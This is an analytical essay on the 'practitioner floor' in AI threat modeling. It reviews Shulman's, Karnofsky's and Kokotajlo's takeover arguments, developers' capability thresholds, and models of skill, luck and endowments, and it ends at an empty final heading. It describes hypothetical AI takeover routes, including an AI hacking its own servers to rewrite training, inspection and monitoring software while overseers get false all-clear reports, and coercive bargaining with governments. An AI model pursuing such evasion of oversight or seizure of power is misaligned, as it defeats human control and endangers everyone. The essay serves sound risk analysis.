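# Using the best human practitioners as a floor in AI threat modeling

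## The claim and where it comes from

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and with what chance of success. Security engineers write threat models for computer networks, and AI developers now write them for their own products. OpenAI keeps one for each dangerous capability it tracks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if staff can trace a causal pathway from that capability to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

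Most threat models start from an adversary that people have already encountered. A bank, for example, knows roughly what burglars can do. People who model catastrophic risks from AI often have to reason about a system that nobody has built yet. Many of them assume that the system will perform at least as well as the best human practitioners in a domain, such as the best politicians, hackers or biologists, and then ask what such a person could achieve. This assumption is the practitioner floor, or "the floor" for short. It is appealing because a sceptic can't dismiss an ability as science fiction if some living person already has it.

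### Shulman's lower bound

The clearest statement of the floor comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI. In the June 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how AI systems with hostile aims could take power from humanity. Shulman thought the question deserved a concrete answer because, if an event is likely, it should not be very hard to produce rough outlines of how it could happen, much as a statistician draws samples from a distribution.

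Patel raised an objection that he expected from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and earlier guest. A strong chess program will almost certainly beat you, but you can't say in advance which moves it will use, because if you could, you would play as well as the program. Shulman replied that we know great chess players build up a better position and later convert it into captures, even though we can't play like them. Similarly, nobody can name the software flaws that a future AI would exploit, but people know a good deal about how hacking, biology and power politics work. Analysts can therefore assume that the AI does things "at least as well as effective human politicians", which Shulman called a lower bound, and ask how much leverage that would give it.

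The objection is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. One can be confident that a very able system will reach its goal without knowing how. How much this matters probably depends on the domain. *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long essay on AI risk from the blog Nintil, accepts that software will keep producing attacks that nobody foresaw, but doubts that an AI could invent an unthinkable new form of social manipulation. If that is right, judging an AI by the best human practitioners may badly understate its ability to attack computers but give a nearly accurate estimate of its ability to manipulate voters.

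"Effective human politicians" is a fairly modest comparison. Over the next forty minutes, Shulman also compares AI with the very best people in a field, and then with someone "better than the world's best by far". Many effective politicians hold a seat for thirty years and never come close to controlling a state, so an argument that depends on an AI seizing a state cannot rest on the AI matching them. The practitioner floor usually refers to the second comparison, in which AI matches the best people in a field.

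Shulman gives hacking the most weight because every control people have over an AI runs on computers, including the software that trains it, the tools that inspect it, and the monitors that limit what it does online. An AI able to break into its own servers could rewrite all of these while its overseers kept receiving reports that all was well. His human comparison is the government of North Korea, which steals money around the world as a source of revenue, with capabilities he calls "puny" beside those of the United States or China. Matching North Korea is a low bar for a state, though a high one for a single hacker. Shulman adds that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not build a nation-scale military, but the money could be used to pay people to do things.

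Shulman argues that designing a pathogen depends far more on scientific skill, and far less on large stocks of equipment, than building conventional military power does. He cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a sign of how far AI can get in biology without continual feedback from experiments, and he expects later systems to have skills "at the extreme of human biosciences capability". He is describing a world in which AI abilities have already grown enormously and AI systems do much of the research on their successors, not the models of 2023. He lists both design and production among the things a weapon-maker must manage, but AlphaFold is evidence only about design.

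The strongest comparison comes in his discussion of bargaining, where a rogue AI offers technology to governments that have fallen behind and threatens those that refuse. "Without assuming magic", he asks readers to consider the range of the most successful human negotiators and politicians, and then to imagine someone far better than any of them who also has much more data about the other side, much of it stolen. This combines two advantages. One is skill, the part of performance that comes from knowing, reasoning and deciding, and that a person could exercise from a computer. The other is part of a practitioner's endowments, which are everything besides skill that they bring to the job, including a body, legal status, reputation, relationships, money, office and access. Stolen secrets count as access. An AI could have the skill without the secrets, or the reverse, and a claim about "the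 best negotiators" leaves unclear which of the two advantages made them the best.

Shulman also grants that there "obviously would be trust issues" between a government and a misbehaving AI, and suggests that the AI could start with benefits the other side can verify at once. When Patel imagines a superhuman chatbot whose propaganda destroys a country's morale, Shulman replies that none of this is a magic weapon, that people resist persuasion a good deal, and that propaganda is one tool in a portfolio. This is in tension with the idea of a negotiator far better than the world's best. If listeners' resistance is what limits persuasion, skill beyond the human maximum may add little.

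### Human level as a deliberately modest assumption

The inference predates the interview. In a passage that Nintil quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that Hitler used oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices to take over a continent, and asked why superintelligences should do worse than humans far less skilled than they are. The Nintil essayist replies that Hitler's success also depended on unforced blunders and on a national grievance he shared with his audience, and that no amount of persuasive skill would have won Germany over to an arbitrary cause.

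Others have used human level for a different purpose, as an assumption so weak that a sceptic ought to accept it. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. The standard argument at the time came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers" such as inventing overwhelming weapons or out-planning every human opponent. Karnofsky set these aside. He assumed an AI with no body that could do anything "a human working remotely from a computer could do", and argued that the danger would remain, mainly because whoever built such a system could run a vast number of copies. He imagined a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation with only an internet connection.

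The Nintil essayist goes further, on the principle that a case should use only the premises it needs. The argument assumes no advanced nanotechnology, no AI that rapidly redesigns itself, and no scientific discovery that would radically empower an AI. It also assumes that the system is only as persuasive as the best con artist alive. The system's remaining advantages are speed, memory and planning. The essayist asks readers to imagine a company the size of Google whose employees share thoughts directly, remember as much as they like and think a hundred times faster than ordinary people. The essayist argues that, given enough time, such a company could threaten humanity's existence, and so could anything more capable.

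Both arguments make modest assumptions about the AI's skill but generous ones about its other advantages. Karnofsky assumes many copies, and his calculation starts with remote workers of average ability but ends with workers more like scientists, software engineers or quantitative traders. The Nintil essayist assumes a hundredfold speed-up and defines the system as having a vastly more accurate picture of the world than any human, at least where competition for resources is concerned. A reader who rejects these assumptions need not accept the conclusion, however low the cap on the AI's persuasive ability.

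These three lines of thought are not independent. Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussing the post, and the Nintil essay includes Shulman's comments on the draft, several of which point to greater danger.

### Floor, ceiling and forecast

A floor is the claim that an AI is at least as capable as the best human practitioner in some domain, and a ceiling is the claim that it is at most as capable. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, such as an AI matching the best practitioner by 2030.

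A floor supports a warning, because if a person at *h* could do the damage, the AI could too. A ceiling supports reassurance, since it puts any feat beyond *h* out of the AI's reach. The con artist example in the Nintil essay instead uses a ceiling to support a warning. The essayist assumes the AI's skill at manipulation is at or below *h*, finds that danger remains, and concludes that removing the cap could only make things worse.

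This shows only that if an AI had these abilities and no more, it would be dangerous. Someone can accept every step of the argument and still doubt that any AI will ever match a skilled con artist. Shulman's floor is the further claim that the systems he has in mind will be at least this good. Writers can easily slip from the first claim to the second, because both use the same human comparison and often the same words. A writer who begins with "suppose it is only as good as our best hackers" can end up treating that supposition as evidence.

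The cap on manipulation is partly a stipulation, but it is also partly a claim about the world that readers can test. Nintil argues that sales and marketing have rewarded people for finding powerful ways to influence others, so if astonishing techniques existed, somebody would probably have found them by now.

The floor is a minimum estimate of what a hostile AI system could do, so a forecast of whether there will be one needs separate support. When Patel asks for the odds of a forcible AI takeover, Shulman answers one in four or one in five, depending on the day. He bases this on how little time people may have to make AI systems safe and whether they could detect and correct bad motives in early ones, and hardly at all on how well an AI could negotiate.

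A "lower bound" can still be a strong claim. Yudkowsky's "lower-bound model" of how an AI would kill everyone relies on advanced nanotechnology, because he bases the bound on what he believes physics allows. Shulman bases his on what people have done, which is a better starting point for persuading a doubter, although it also raises every question about how those people did it.

### Expert level in developers' safety frameworks

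In September 2023, three months after the interview, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy for managing catastrophic risk. It set out the protections that each level of AI capability would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, traces the influence of such frameworks on laws in California, New York and the European Union. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers with policies of this kind. These policies all use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer must add safeguards.

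Several thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks now use a human expert, or a staff of experts, as the benchmark. The frameworks in force are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which OpenAI still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach.

| Threshold | Human comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Stands in, for a well-resourced team, for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
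| Anthropic: automated AI research | Replaces all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
| Google: automated AI research | Does all the work of any Google team that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, "High" | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline |
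| OpenAI: self-improvement, "Critical" | Works as a superhuman research scientist (a large, sustained speed-up in progress also counts) |

The rows cover much the same range as Shulman's comparisons, from a competent professional to someone better than the best, but a threshold works differently from a floor. Shulman assumes that the AI has reached expert level and asks what follows, whereas a developer has to determine whether a particular model has reached it. Until the developer finds that it has, or can no longer rule it out, expert level serves as a provisional ceiling. Developers now face such decisions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

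Google's staff identify the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm and set each critical threshold at the smallest set of capabilities an AI would need to do so. Shulman's lower bound is a different kind of minimum, the least capability an AI would have. For weapons and hacking, Google measures uplift, which is how much more people can do with the AI's help than without it, and does not require parity with experts. A model might give a beginner a dangerous amount of uplift while remaining well short of the best specialists.

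Even when developers compare a model with people, readers often cannot tell who those people were. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that some claims of a model scoring above the human average do not make clear how expert the humans were. They ask developers to state the threat model behind each test, the results that would confirm or rule out a worrying capability, and how they recruited the people in the comparison.

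Shulman stated the floor for politics, a field in which neither Google nor OpenAI has such an expert threshold. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025, as it explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Google has a level for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches that level by systematically and substantially changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, whether or not a gifted politician could do the same.

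## What the inference assumes

People who use the practitioner floor usually go from a claim about skill ("it negotiates as well as our best negotiators") to a claim about results ("so it could get what they get"). This inference also assumes that the AI has the practitioners' relevant endowments, meaning the things other than skill that their results depend on. For example, an AI could know everything a great politician knows but be unable to win an election because it can't stand for one.

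### Skill and endowments

Write the chance of success at a task, *P*, as a function of skill, *s*, and endowments, *e*:

*P* = *f*(*s*, *e*)

Suppose that more of either never lowers the chance. The best human practitioner has skill *s*ₕ and endowments *e*ₕ, and the AI has *s*ₐ and *e*ₐ. The floor on skill is the claim that *s*ₐ ≥ *s*ₕ, but a threat model needs *f*(*s*ₐ, *e*ₐ) ≥ *f*(*s*ₕ, *e*ₕ). This follows at once if the AI's endowments are no worse than the human's. If they are worse, it holds only when

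*f*(*s*ₐ, *e*ₐ) − *f*(*s*ₕ, *e*ₐ) ≥ *f*(*s*ₕ, *e*ₕ) − *f*(*s*ₕ, *e*ₐ)

The left side is what the AI's extra skill adds, given the endowments it has. The right side is what the human would lose by working with the AI's endowments instead of her own. Suppose a famous mediator settles 80% of her disputes, but would settle only 30% if the parties had never heard of her and she could only send them messages. To match her, an AI that has no reputation and works only by message must make up those 50 points through extra skill.

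An AI can have more of one endowment than any human and still lack another. It might have more stolen data than any diplomat but no legal right to sign a treaty. "No worse" therefore has to hold for every endowment that the task requires, unless a surplus of one can replace another. If a contract needs a living person's signature, for example, no other endowment can replace it, and an AI without one will fail however skilled it is.

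Skill sometimes makes up for worse endowments. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, participants estimated the chances of political events, such as a North Korean missile launch by a given date. The best had no special knowledge of most of the questions, but they were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts who could read classified files, according to *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a preprint on the limits of AI ability.

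The same preprint gives a reason why extra skill may add little in some fields. People become experts by practising with good feedback, and in fields that don't provide it, experienced practitioners may be hardly better than novices. In 1992 the researcher Shanteau put court judges, clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and stock brokers in this group. Matching the best of them would gain an AI very little. It's harder to say whether an AI could do much better than them. Shanteau also listed intelligence analysts, and Tetlock's forecasters beat them. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that long-range political forecasting is impossible, because highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. If they are right, *f* is flat there, and more skill will not raise it.

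### Two readings of "advanced AI"

Some writers define advanced AI as a system that beats the top experts at every cognitive task. Those experts' skill is then a floor by definition. No one knows whether or when such a system will exist, and a threat model built on the definition applies only once one does.

Other writers mean a system from a particular date, such as the best model available in 2028. The floor is then an empirical claim about that system, and it can be true for hacking but not for politics. Someone who defends the floor by definition and then applies it to 2028 models has not shown that those models meet the definition.

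Published definitions of superintelligence tend to cover almost every task rather than every task. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. A reader of the project's blog objected to similar wording in its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because the project hadn't specified what "virtually" covers. The exceptions matter for a threat model because one of them could be the task on which the whole plan depends. The forecast also treats full automation of coding as a separate milestone from superintelligence, so a predicted date for automated coding can't serve as the date when AI will match the best diplomats.

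*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a finer scale called Levels of AGI, first published in 2023. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only adults who have the relevant skill, which for writing English means those who are literate and fluent.

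Even a high rating on this scale would not establish the floor. In a profession of 10,000 people, about a hundred are at or above the 99th percentile, and the best of them may be far better than the rest. A general system also receives a rating if it performs at that level on *most* cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues expect performance to be uneven. They suggest that the required share will be very high but probably not 100%, because individual people are inconsistent too. Their scale excludes physical tasks and rates what a system could do rather than what it achieves once deployed, so it mainly measures skill and captures little about endowments.

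### Uneven ability

Human abilities go together closely enough that people routinely infer one from another. A barrister who can argue a difficult appeal, for example, can almost certainly count the chairs in the courtroom. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this habit misleads us about machines. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and to mix brilliant insight with bizarre errors even within a single domain. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but those scores don't show that the models can respond flexibly to the range of situations a person handles.

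On this view, evidence for the floor has to cover the particular tasks that a plan requires. A chatbot's failure at a children's riddle does not refute the floor in hacking. Nor is the floor in politics established if the same chatbot writes a superb speech, because speeches are only part of a politician's work.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) goes further and argues that developers should not aim for generality at all. It starts from the observation that people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is not good at chess compared with the best programs, and he seems good only because people compare him with other people. Evolution tuned humans for the tasks that kept them alive, and people rarely notice the tasks they can't do.

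Their argument against general machines is that resources are limited. The "No Free Lunch" theorem implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem, so a system that spends a fixed budget on a few tasks should beat one that spreads the same budget over many. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time and memory, so they can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

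The theorem is a good reason to doubt that a machine could do every possible task well, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one could match the best people at every human job. Human jobs are a tiny, closely related set of problems, and learning one often helps with the next. Competition for resources could still leave a general system behind the best human in some fields for years.

Specialisation would not make AI safe either. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do. Someone who wanted a superhuman hacker could then train one without waiting for a machine that also negotiates well. Their argument is a stronger objection to scenarios like Shulman's, in which one AI hacks its own servers, designs pathogens and bargains with governments. Each of those skills might come from a different system, trained at a different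 time, and somebody would have to combine them.

### How fast AI passes through the human range

If a system is competent in a field but still below the field's best practitioners, the floor is too high for now, and how long it stays too high depends on how fast AI improves. Yudkowsky argues that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. If engineers can cross that distance as easily as its size suggests, an AI that reaches mediocre human ability will soon surpass every human, and a modeler who assumes the floor a little early will be wrong only briefly.

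*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, compares this argument with the historical record and finds that machines had generally taken decades to go from low to top human performance. It adds that the similarity of human brains proves little. Runners' bodies also share nearly the same design, but the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. A random fault can make a machine much worse without making it any easier to improve.

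Chess is the best-documented case. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. No program's rating passed the highest human rating until 2006, about 49 years after the beginner-level program. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go took more than 30 years, from some point before 1987 to 2017.

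The last part of the climb in Go was far quicker. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs went from never having won a professional game to beating the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in about six months. People who expect AI to move quickly through the range of human ability often cite this. Critics object that it measures progress only from professional level. By 2011 a program called Zen already played better than the great majority of hobbyists, and Lee still won a game in 2016. A modeler worried about the damage an ordinary professional could do should use the longer period, which starts at amateur level, while one worried only about champions has some reason to use the shorter one.

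Critics of the fast story also say that even a few years of roughly human-level AI would change the outcome, because defenders would have the same AI workers as attackers and people would have had time to see how such systems fail. Others reply that lessons from systems too weak to seize power may not apply to systems strong enough to do so. The practitioner floor can't settle this disagreement, because it leaves out how well prepared the rest of the world will be.

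AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in either game. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues still rated the leading language models "Emerging" at mathematics, at best somewhat better than an unskilled person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists advances from the following three years, including AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which the best human mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

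AI Impacts warned that most of its cases were board games and that progress elsewhere might look different. Progress in mathematics has looked different, even though a computer can check results there, as it can in chess and Go, so a developer can give a model accurate feedback on a huge number of attempts. A politician may wait years to learn whether a decision was wise, or never find out. The speed of progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about politics, and a modeler who uses the floor should give a separate date for each field.

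### A plan with five steps

Most routes to catastrophe require several steps to succeed in order. If a plan has five such steps, its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Who attempts the plan | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert, 0.9 at every step | 0.9⁵ | 59% |
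| AI, 0.99 at four steps and 0.3 at the fifth | 0.99⁴ × 0.3 | 29% |
| The same AI, with the fifth step delegated at 0.8 | 0.99⁴ × 0.8 | 77% |
| The same AI without delegation, ten independent tries | 1 − (1 − 0.288)¹⁰ | 97% |

The AI beats the expert at four of the five steps but succeeds overall half as often. Improving at those four steps would barely help, since even perfect performance on them would raise its overall success rate only to 30%. To match the expert overall, it needs about a 61% chance of success at the fifth step, which is still lower than the expert's. The conclusion can therefore hold even if the floor doesn't hold at every step.

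Delegation means having a person or machine do a step that the AI cannot do itself. It removes most of the weakness here, provided the AI can find someone willing and able. The expert's 0.9 is also uncertain, because luck may explain much of a famous record.

The 97% figure for ten tries is the least trustworthy because it assumes that the attempts are independent. The 0.3 might instead reflect the modeler's ignorance. If there is a 30% chance that the AI can do the fifth step every time and a 70% chance that it can never do it, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is about 30%, hardly better than for a single try. Running ten copies of the same model may not help either, since they are likely to share blind spots.

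Repetition also helps an attacker less when failures use up resources or get noticed. A bank that catches a fraudulent transfer will change its checks, and police may seize the attacker's equipment. If each failed try has an even chance of ending the campaign, the chance of success within ten tries falls from 97% to about 45%, even when the tries are otherwise independent. If the first failure always ends the campaign, the chance falls to 29%, the same as for a single try.

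### Single-try and consistent accuracy

Kelly and colleagues measured how consistently current models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. From the results, Kelly and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a single try and the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row.

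The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score, which requires every answer to be right. Small differences between models also grew, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try to 29.4 points behind on the strict score.

The errors were far from independent. At Astra's 97.8% accuracy per try, sixteen independent answers to a question would all be right about 70% of the time. Astra's were all right 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on the same few questions. For the same reason, giving it four tries at a question instead of one raised its chance of getting at least one right answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%. Other models were more erratic. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half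 from questions that it sometimes got right.

Rewording a question helped more than repeating it. Among the twelve highest-scoring models, failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others. An attacker who varies the approach after a failure may therefore do much better than one who repeats it. Switching to another company's model is less reliable than rewording, because different models often failed on the same version. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version.

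Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, most often misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. The models and the human testers had trouble with nearly opposite tasks. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but they found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which was hard for the models. Extra reasoning helped little on visual questions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 points on visual ones.

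These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. They also don't show that people are more consistent. Human testers, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is below the best models' single-try accuracy, and nobody asked them to repeat the test. The test used ordinary people and simple puzzles, so it can't show whether an AI matches the best practitioner in any profession. It does suggest where a weak fifth step might occur. An AI that can prove theorems may still be unreliable if the plan depends on reading a cluttered camera image.

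## Which humans to compare with: luck, teams and numbers

"The best practitioner" can mean the most skilled person in a field or the person with the best results. Writers on AI risk usually use the second meaning, because anyone can see results. Shulman's argument about bargaining, for example, starts from "the most successful human negotiators and politicians". If luck helped those people, an AI with the same skill would usually achieve less than they did, so the floor is too high. The floor can also be too low, because organisations do things that no single person can, and a company can run one AI as thousands of copies.

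### How much of a record is luck

Suppose 1,000 people work in a field and each person's result is the sum of skill and luck. Skill and luck are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the most skilled person is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in skill.

The person with the best result is usually not the most skilled. If each person's result is the sum of skill and luck, and these are independent standard normal variables, the results have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = √2. The best of 1,000 results then averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. Skill and luck contribute equally to this average, so the record-holder's expected skill is about 2.29. Typically, about eleven of the 1,000 people have more skill than that.

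With ordinary luck, an AI with a skill of 2.29 would get a result of 2.29, half the record. Its chance of equalling the record in a single attempt is about 1%. Even an AI as skilled as the most skilled of the thousand would equal it only about 9% of the time.

The gap depends on how much of the variation in results comes from skill. If that share is *r*, the record-holder's expected skill is 3.24 × √*r*. When the share is 90%, which might be right for a chess player's score over many games, expected skill is 3.07. When it is 20%, expected skill is 1.45, and about seventy of the thousand people are more skilled than the record-holder.

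Luck also makes the record-holder's skill easier to match, since it is 2.29 rather than 3.24. An AI can make up for average luck by trying many times. With a skill of 2.29 and a hundred independent attempts, it has about a two-in-three chance of equalling the record at least once.

A long run of successes is better evidence of skill than one success, provided that the successes are independent. In politics they rarely are, because winning one office brings the money and allies that help win the next. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains the possible effect using a model from Denrell and Liu (2012). In the model, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early success breeds later success, and people differ less in merit than in the strength of this reinforcement. Extreme success then mostly indicates strong reinforcement of early luck, so the top performers can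 have *lower* expected merit than the people just below them. If performance were simply the sum of skill and luck, a better result would always mean higher expected skill.

Pop music seems to fit the model. An analysis of 8,297 acts in the American charts from 1980 to 2008 found that after a Top 20 hit, an artist's next single was predicted to reach no higher than 40 to 45 on average. The best predicted position for the next single belonged to artists who had peaked between 22 and 30. *Top performance and strategic opportunities*, a summary of Denrell's research, extends the point to companies, arguing that where success makes further success more likely, even sustained top performance may reveal less about skill than moderately good performance does. Chart positions are weak evidence about statesmen, and the model applies only where its assumptions hold.

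Liu and Tsay also describe two older models by the organisation theorist James March. In the first, repeated selection removes the least skilled, so the survivors differ little in skill and much of what happens to them afterwards depends on chance. March found a similar pattern in the careers of Wisconsin school superintendents. In the second, very many firms compete. The winner is probably the one with the most variable results, even if its average was poor, so the most famous person in a field may just be the one who took the biggest risk.

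### Lyndon Johnson

Patel, who had just reviewed Robert Caro's biographies of Lyndon Johnson, mentioned Johnson to Shulman as an example of what a human politician can already do. For decades Johnson convinced conservative and often racist southern politicians that he was their ally. They promoted and funded him, and in Patel's view he did more for liberalism as president than anyone since Franklin Roosevelt. If one man could mislead so many shrewd people for so long, an AI with his skill might do the same.

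Johnson's wider reputation rests on the laws he got through Congress. In Good Authority's *The power of Lyndon Johnson is a myth*, the historian Julian Zelizer argues that Johnson owed them largely to circumstances. The civil rights movement, unions and churches pressed legislators in their home districts. The November 1964 election gave the Democrats majorities of 295 to 140 in the House and 68 to 32 in the Senate, and most of the major legislation came after it. Republicans supplied votes Johnson needed, and one of their leaders had largely agreed on a framework for the voting rights bill with the attorney general before the Selma marches began.

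The 1966 midterm elections then shrank those majorities, and in the following years Congress passed only a handful of Johnson's proposals. "I'm not master of a damn thing," he complained. Johnson was presumably no less skilled than before, so in the earlier formula *s* stayed much the same while *e* fell, and the results fell with it. The comparison isn't clean, because the Vietnam War was also dividing his party and straining the budget.

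The political scientist Grossmann argues in *What LBJ can teach us about ending gridlock* that large majorities don't explain everything either. He compiled 790 significant changes in American domestic policy since 1945 from histories of the subject. More than 40% dated from 1961 to 1976, twice the rate of other years, and the difference remained after he accounted for party control and polarisation. Grossmann thinks individual skill mattered, but historians almost never credited the presidents of that period with acting alone. Johnson had productive connections to more than 260 legislators, interest groups and others. Many kept working together after he left office, and Richard Nixon's administration was just as active in domestic policy.

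This gives skill more credit than Zelizer does, but it's skill exercised through relationships, which are endowments. Johnson also worked hard at gathering information. *Targeting the Treatment*, a study of his lobbying, reports that he woke up studying counts of how members planned to vote and went to bed reading the record of their debates. An AI could gather this information more thoroughly than he did. But according to the same study, little is known about how he helped build winning coalitions, despite all the anecdotes, so it's hard to say what "matching Johnson" would require.

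Most of this doesn't undermine Patel's own point about deception. Johnson did keep his patrons' trust for decades, but we know about him because he succeeded. Ambitious politicians whose patrons saw through them early don't get multi-volume biographies, and without counting them we can't tell how often someone with Johnson's skill would succeed.

### The conquistadors

Shulman's historical example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where a very small band with better weapons became the core of a coalition that overthrew an empire. Kokotajlo (2020) makes the case at length in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque,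 usually with about a thousand European troops, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo accepts that technology mattered but doubts that it was enough. He thinks that 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that they would have lacked the strategic and diplomatic cunning that the Europeans had acquired in earlier conquests. He concludes that an AI might take over with technology and cunning that are better than its opponents', "but not that much better".

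The figure of 500 men badly understates the force that won. By Kokotajlo's own numbers, the final assault involved about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards were roughly 1% of the army. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without those allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They first fought the Spaniards, then joined them, bringing tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, knowledge of the terrain, food and a safe place to retreat.

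The Tlaxcaltecs had their own aims. Mesoamerican powers usually taxed the peoples they defeated and let them run their own affairs, so the allies had reason to expect a very different outcome from the one Spain imposed. Even so, Tlaxcala kept partial autonomy for the rest of the century.

Kokotajlo doesn't dispute the importance of allies. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. Shulman also notes that most of the troops were local. The case therefore shows that a small group can end up ruling a much larger population without defeating it alone, but not what 500 skilled people can achieve wherever they land. An adversary as cunning as Cortés would still need an ally like Tlaxcala, a strong power with a grievance and a reason to think the newcomer would be useful.

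The effect of disease is harder to judge. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru it arrived before Pizarro, killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and set off a civil war between two of the emperor's other sons. *The Conquest of the Mainland*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, gives two arguments against treating disease as decisive. The Aztecs went on resisting long after the epidemic, and most of the army attacking them was also native, so smallpox should have hurt both sides.

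The timing still suggests that the epidemic helped Cortés. He had entered the city before the epidemic, and in June 1520 the Aztecs drove him out, killing about half of the Spaniards. He took the city only afterward, but he had also gathered more allies by then, so the two causes are hard to separate. After critics raised disease, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories.

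Afonso is his best evidence here, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese, and some of their enemies had more cannon than they did. But Afonso had more support from home, and he wanted to hold ports and never tried to conquer the empires behind them.

These conquerors may seem exceptional partly because they were selected for having succeeded. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation can't be a coincidence. That is a good argument against pure luck, but it doesn't show that cunning made the difference, because the conquerors also shared ships, steel and, in the Americas, resistance to Old World diseases. Other Spaniards had the same advantages and failed. In 1527 Pánfilo de Narváez set out for Florida with about 600 people, and four survived. Kokotajlo estimates that perhaps six to twelve parties wandered around the Americas and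 died of starvation or something similar, and says this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. Those parties found no empire to conquer, so their failures are weak evidence about the odds of conquering one, but they do show how much depended on where an expedition landed.

### Organisations as the comparison

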